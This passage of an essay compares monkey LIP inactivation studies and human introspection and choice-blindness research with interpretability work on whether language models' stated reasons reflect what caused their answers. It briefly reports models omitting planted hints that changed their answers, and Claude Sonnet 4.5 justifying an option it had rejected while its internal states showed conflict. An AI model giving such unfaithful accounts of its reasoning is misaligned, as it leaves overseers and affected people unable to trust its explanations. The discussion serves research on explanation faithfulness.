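A second region, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), looks like an even better place to find the monkey's decision. While the monkey watches the dots, LIP neurons' firing gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is stronger, as if the neurons were adding up the evidence. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas and then silenced each with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons firing. They measured how closely a neuron's firing tracked the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation.

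| Area | Link between firing and choice | Fall in sensitivity to motion after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

LIP activity predicted the choice better than activity in the other area, yet the monkeys could apparently do without LIP. Recordings confirmed that the drug had silenced the LIP neurons. The drug also affected behavior in a separate task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets and chose the one on the affected side less often.

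On this evidence LIP resembles h2, the idle rent unit in the credit network. But Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, where they silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and tracked the monkeys' choices over time. During the first 100 trials, all four monkeys became biased against the target on the affected side. The bias then faded and had nearly gone after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Other parts of the brain had evidently learned to compensate.

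Katz and colleagues looked for compensation and found no sign of it, but they may have silenced too few of the relevant neurons to produce an effect that could fade. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a null result doesn't rule out a causal role. Their own result doesn't establish what that role is, because silencing LIP consistently changed which side the monkeys favoured but not how well they distinguished the two directions. The monkeys might have favoured one side because they lost some of the evidence for the other, or because targets on the other side became less attractive.

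### How well people report their reasons

Unlike monkeys, people can explain their choices, but psychologists have found many cases in which the explanations are wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known collection of these cases. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

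In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. A student who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, might be more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, the hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as reasons for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

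People also report influences that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact.

These studies resemble the experiments with planted hints, in which language models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. But the studies don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit, though, that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

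The results also describe groups, so the researchers could tell that many of the explanations left something out, but not which ones. If the hints raised an answer's frequency from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been one of them. Similarly, with four identical pairs of stockings, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair even if position had no influence.

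*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, that the stocking study tests the wrong thing. People who introspect on a decision attend to the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of that process. This is a fair defence of introspection, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what caused the decision, and an accurate report of what deciding felt like would not help them.

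#### Choice blindness

In later research, psychologists gave people an option they had not chosen and asked them to justify choosing it. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) connect this work with Nisbett and Wilson's article, whose legacy they call mixed. In the original experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap on only 13% of these trials. On the rest, they usually gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that these explanations did not differ significantly from genuine ones in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were.

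Psychologists named the effect "choice blindness" on the assumption that people who said nothing had noticed nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) tested that assumption. The 41 participants each chose one photograph from each of 30 pairs on a computer, which later showed the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one on eight trials. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps when they happened. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs, which raised the total identified to 92.1%. Of the pairs they picked, 90% were correct, compared with the 27% expected from guessing.

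Ten participants reported none of the swaps during the experiment but identified most of them later. Nine of the ten said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for them. Participants' pupils also widened more when a swapped picture appeared, even on trials where they said nothing. Wider pupils alone don't prove that someone consciously noticed the swap, but 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changes before the researchers explained them.

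The results of the computer task show that a fluent justification is poor evidence of what someone knows about their own choice. They don't show that most people in the original experiment had noticed, because the computer task gave participants five seconds to study each picture and involved no sleight of hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved somewhat similarly when researchers committed it to an option it had rejected. It usually argued for the option, while the Jacobian lens showed "BUT". In both cases, a measurement independent of the explanation revealed a conflict missing from it.

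### Copying, editing and fixed weights

Researchers can run a network on the same question again, changing only the order of the options and keeping any random choices the same, to find out whether the order affected a particular answer. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this for any of their shoppers, because they could not return a shopper to the same moment with the stockings in a different order. Researchers can also set any activation to an exact value, whereas Newsome and colleagues could only estimate which neurons their current reached. The evidence on causal questions can therefore be much better for a network than for a person. But researchers can know exactly which activations they changed and still disagree about what those activations represented.

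A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, which also makes some experiments easier to interpret. The monkeys learned to manage without LIP over a few hundred trials, but a network with fixed weights can't learn to compensate for a state that researchers have erased. If the erasure has no effect, the network may already have had a backup, but it didn't acquire one during the experiment.

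Fixed weights are more of a limitation for the model itself. A doctor who discovers that a thermometer is broken will still distrust it tomorrow, but a model that learns this from a conversation will normally lose the information when the conversation ends, unless another system stores it. Its reasons affect less of its later behaviour than a person's do. This is a much weaker conclusion than that of the frozen-weights argument, which is that a prompt can't give a model a motivating reason at all.

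### Training on a loss

Animals can see motion because seeing it helped their ancestors survive, and each animal's experience also shapes how its visual system develops. A network's states have their functions because training adjusted the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones the trainer wanted.

Developers can record a network's training and repeat it with altered data, but biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the visual cortex. This difference helps anyone who thinks that a representation's learning history determines its content, and who therefore denies that an accidental duplicate, which lacks that history, has reasons.

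The disadvantage is that a training loss may set a narrower standard of success than survival does. An animal that misjudges where a predator is may die. In pre-training, a false belief about predators doesn't raise a model's loss so long as the model predicts the text correctly, so we have less reason to think its states are about predators at all. Training on tasks with real outcomes, such as whether a program runs, brings the model's situation closer to the animal's.

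The monkeys in these experiments are somewhat like networks, because they learned to judge the dots through long training with drinks as rewards. Katz and colleagues suggest that extensive training might have produced the decision signals in LIP.

### Imitating human justifications

A language model's training text contains a vast number of explanations people have given for their actions. Claude may have learned to explain how it does sums by imitating such text, and a model could learn to justify loan decisions in the same way, regardless of what causes those decisions. A sensible explanation from a model is therefore weaker evidence of how it made a decision than the same explanation from a person who had never heard anyone justify a loan.

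No actual loan officer is in that position, and people seem to rely on common assumptions about behaviour more than they realise. In the *Rabbit, Run* study, some students who had not read the deleted passages predicted how those passages would have affected them. Their predictions closely matched the mistaken reports of the students who had read them. If people can produce the same report without the experience, the report probably depends a good deal on general ideas about what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson also describe research on bystanders, who are less likely to help a person in distress when others are present. The bystanders denied that the others had influenced them, and people who only heard about the experiments also predicted no influence.

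Imitation is a reason not to take a model's explanations at face value, but it doesn't set models completely apart from people. The more important difference is that we can compare what a person says with what they do over many years, including when they think nobody is watching. A model's conduct is often text of a kind it has also learned to imitate, so researchers have more need to look at its internal states.

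### Persons and their parts

Philosophers distinguish personal from subpersonal descriptions, a distinction Daniel Dennett introduced in 1969. A personal description is about a whole person, such as a woman who sees a bus, believes it is hers and runs for it. A subpersonal description is about the parts and processes that make this possible, such as the cells in her visual cortex that respond to the moving bus. Gottlieb and colleagues note that the visual system's inferences about a scene are also subpersonal, because the person doesn't make them.

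Reasons, in the ordinary sense, belong to a whole person rather than to parts of her brain. A woman runs because her bus is leaving, and although the firing of certain cells is part of how she responds to the bus, it is not her reason for running. Similarly, suppose a model has a state that represents "low income" and lowers an applicant's credit limit because of that content. Finding that state would not yet show that anyone or anything had lowered the limit because the applicant's income was low, since there would also have to be a subject whose reason it was.

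With people, it is usually obvious who the subject is. With a language model, it could be the set of weights that every conversation shares, one running instance of the model, or the character that instance is playing. Gottlieb and colleagues usually mean the underlying model, and hope that nothing depends on the choice. But their frozen-weights argument seems to depend on it. Suppose one of a thousand running instances is told that a thermometer is broken. If the subject is the shared weights, it has learned nothing, because they have not changed. But the instance has new information that may change its answer.

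Role-play also makes it harder to tell whose reasons a model's arguments express. A model playing a dishonest legal assistant may give arguments that it would criticise in its usual role. We could say that the arguments express the character's reasons, while the model's own reason for giving them is that the user asked it to play the part. It is unclear whether this distinction describes two sets of reasons inside the system or just two convenient ways of talking about its output.

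Responsibility also requires a subject. Boghossian regards taking premises to support a conclusion as something we ourselves do, which is why others can hold us responsible for reasoning badly. An applicant can blame a loan officer who rejected them because of their surname. If a model did the same, the applicant would complain to the lender or the developer. Reasons are harder to attribute to "the model" when it is unsettled what the subject is. Researchers can still find out whether a surname counted against an applicant, and the lender can correct that without deciding whose reason it was.

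### A workspace without loops

Some information in a person's brain is available to the person as a whole for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning. According to global workspace theory, this happens when the brain broadcasts the information to many specialised processes. The J-space seems to do a similar job in a language model, so it may be the best candidate for linking a model's parts to anything resembling a personal level.

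*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges important differences between the brain's workspace and the model's. Broadcasting in the brain depends on recurrent loops, in which regions send signals back and forth, whereas in the model it happens within a single forward pass, the one-way run through the layers that produces the next token. According to global workspace theory, information also enters the brain's workspace through a sudden, competitive process called ignition. Concepts compete to some extent for a place in the model's J-space, but it is unclear whether this process resembles ignition.

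Loops in the brain let a person hold on to a thought and reconsider it. During one forward pass, a model can't send a conclusion back to an earlier layer to recheck the premise. It can do something like this over several tokens, by writing down a conclusion and then reading it. It can also use stored states from earlier tokens that it never put into words. The lack of loops therefore limits a model most when it has to answer at once. A person who answers without stopping to think may also fail to check their premises, but we don't usually conclude that they had no reason for the answer.

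Causes are easier to separate from effects in a transformer than in a brain, because a transformer's later layers can't affect earlier ones at the same token. In a brain, activity in the visual cortex that matches an animal's choice may help cause the choice, or it may result from feedback from regions where the choice has already begun to form. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes experiments on four macaques that compared such signals before and after silencing local neurons, to separate the causal part from the rest. In a transformer, if an early layer already contains the answer, later layers at that token can't have put it there. The answer may still have come from an earlier token, so a researcher should check whether the model had already computed it by then.

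### Whether people meet the standard

Researchers who test a model's stated reasons want to show that an internal state influenced the model's behavior because of its content, and that the model's explanation depends on that state. Almost no ordinary human decisions have been tested this way, and many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants would presumably have failed the second test. If we still say that people act for reasons, it may seem unfair to hold models to a stricter standard.

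Everyone sometimes misreports what influenced them, but people still act for reasons. Likewise, Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't show that it had no reason for its answer. With people, we can see from their behavior that they respond to reasons, without asking what they were thinking. For example, someone walking to a shop turns back on hearing that it has closed, and sets off again on learning that this was a mistake. People constantly adjust in this way, even when the shop is unfamiliar and the news is unexpected.

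A different reply is that human reasons rest on a social practice, as Sellars and Brandom emphasise, and never rested on introspection. Someone who gives a reason accepts certain obligations. A shopper who says she chose the stockings for their finer knit has to withdraw the claim if a friend shows her that all four pairs are the same. If she insists that the knit matters to her, her friends can expect her to care about it the next time she buys stockings. On this view, whether she will stand by what she said matters more than whether she correctly detected what moved her.

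Some experiments suggest that reasons given after the fact can affect later behaviour. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which people who were given an option they had rejected came to prefer it, and others in which people's political attitudes shifted. Their own results make it less certain that those people were unaware of the swap. Still, people who knowingly defend an option they rejected may also persuade themselves.

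The social account explains why we can rely on one another's reasons despite our poor self-knowledge, but it can't fully explain what it is to have a reason. Suppose an employer rejects someone because of the candidate's accent but cites a lack of experience. The employer may defend this explanation well and even hold later candidates to the same standard. The candidate would still want to know whether the accent had made the difference, and a court might too. We ask for reasons partly to find out what moved someone, so stated reasons would be much less useful if they had no connection with what moved people.

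Language models can take part in some of this practice. Within a conversation, users can challenge a model's reason, and the model can defend or withdraw it. But in Park and colleagues' experiment, several open-weight models gave up correct answers when they lost one piece of support but still had another, which suggests that models don't yet do this reliably. A model that withdraws a bad reason in one conversation may also give it again in the next, because the correction doesn't carry over. And although a developer can retrain a model that reasons badly, the developer or the lender, not the model, has to answer to the applicant.

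Unlike a model, a loan officer can promise to treat the next applicant differently, and a manager can hold the officer to that promise. But nobody can rerun the officer's decision with only the applicant's accent changed. A lender can rerun a model's decision with such a change, and can also alter the internal states involved. If an applicant disputes the model's explanation, the lender can run these tests on that applicant's case rather than only reporting how the model usually behaves.
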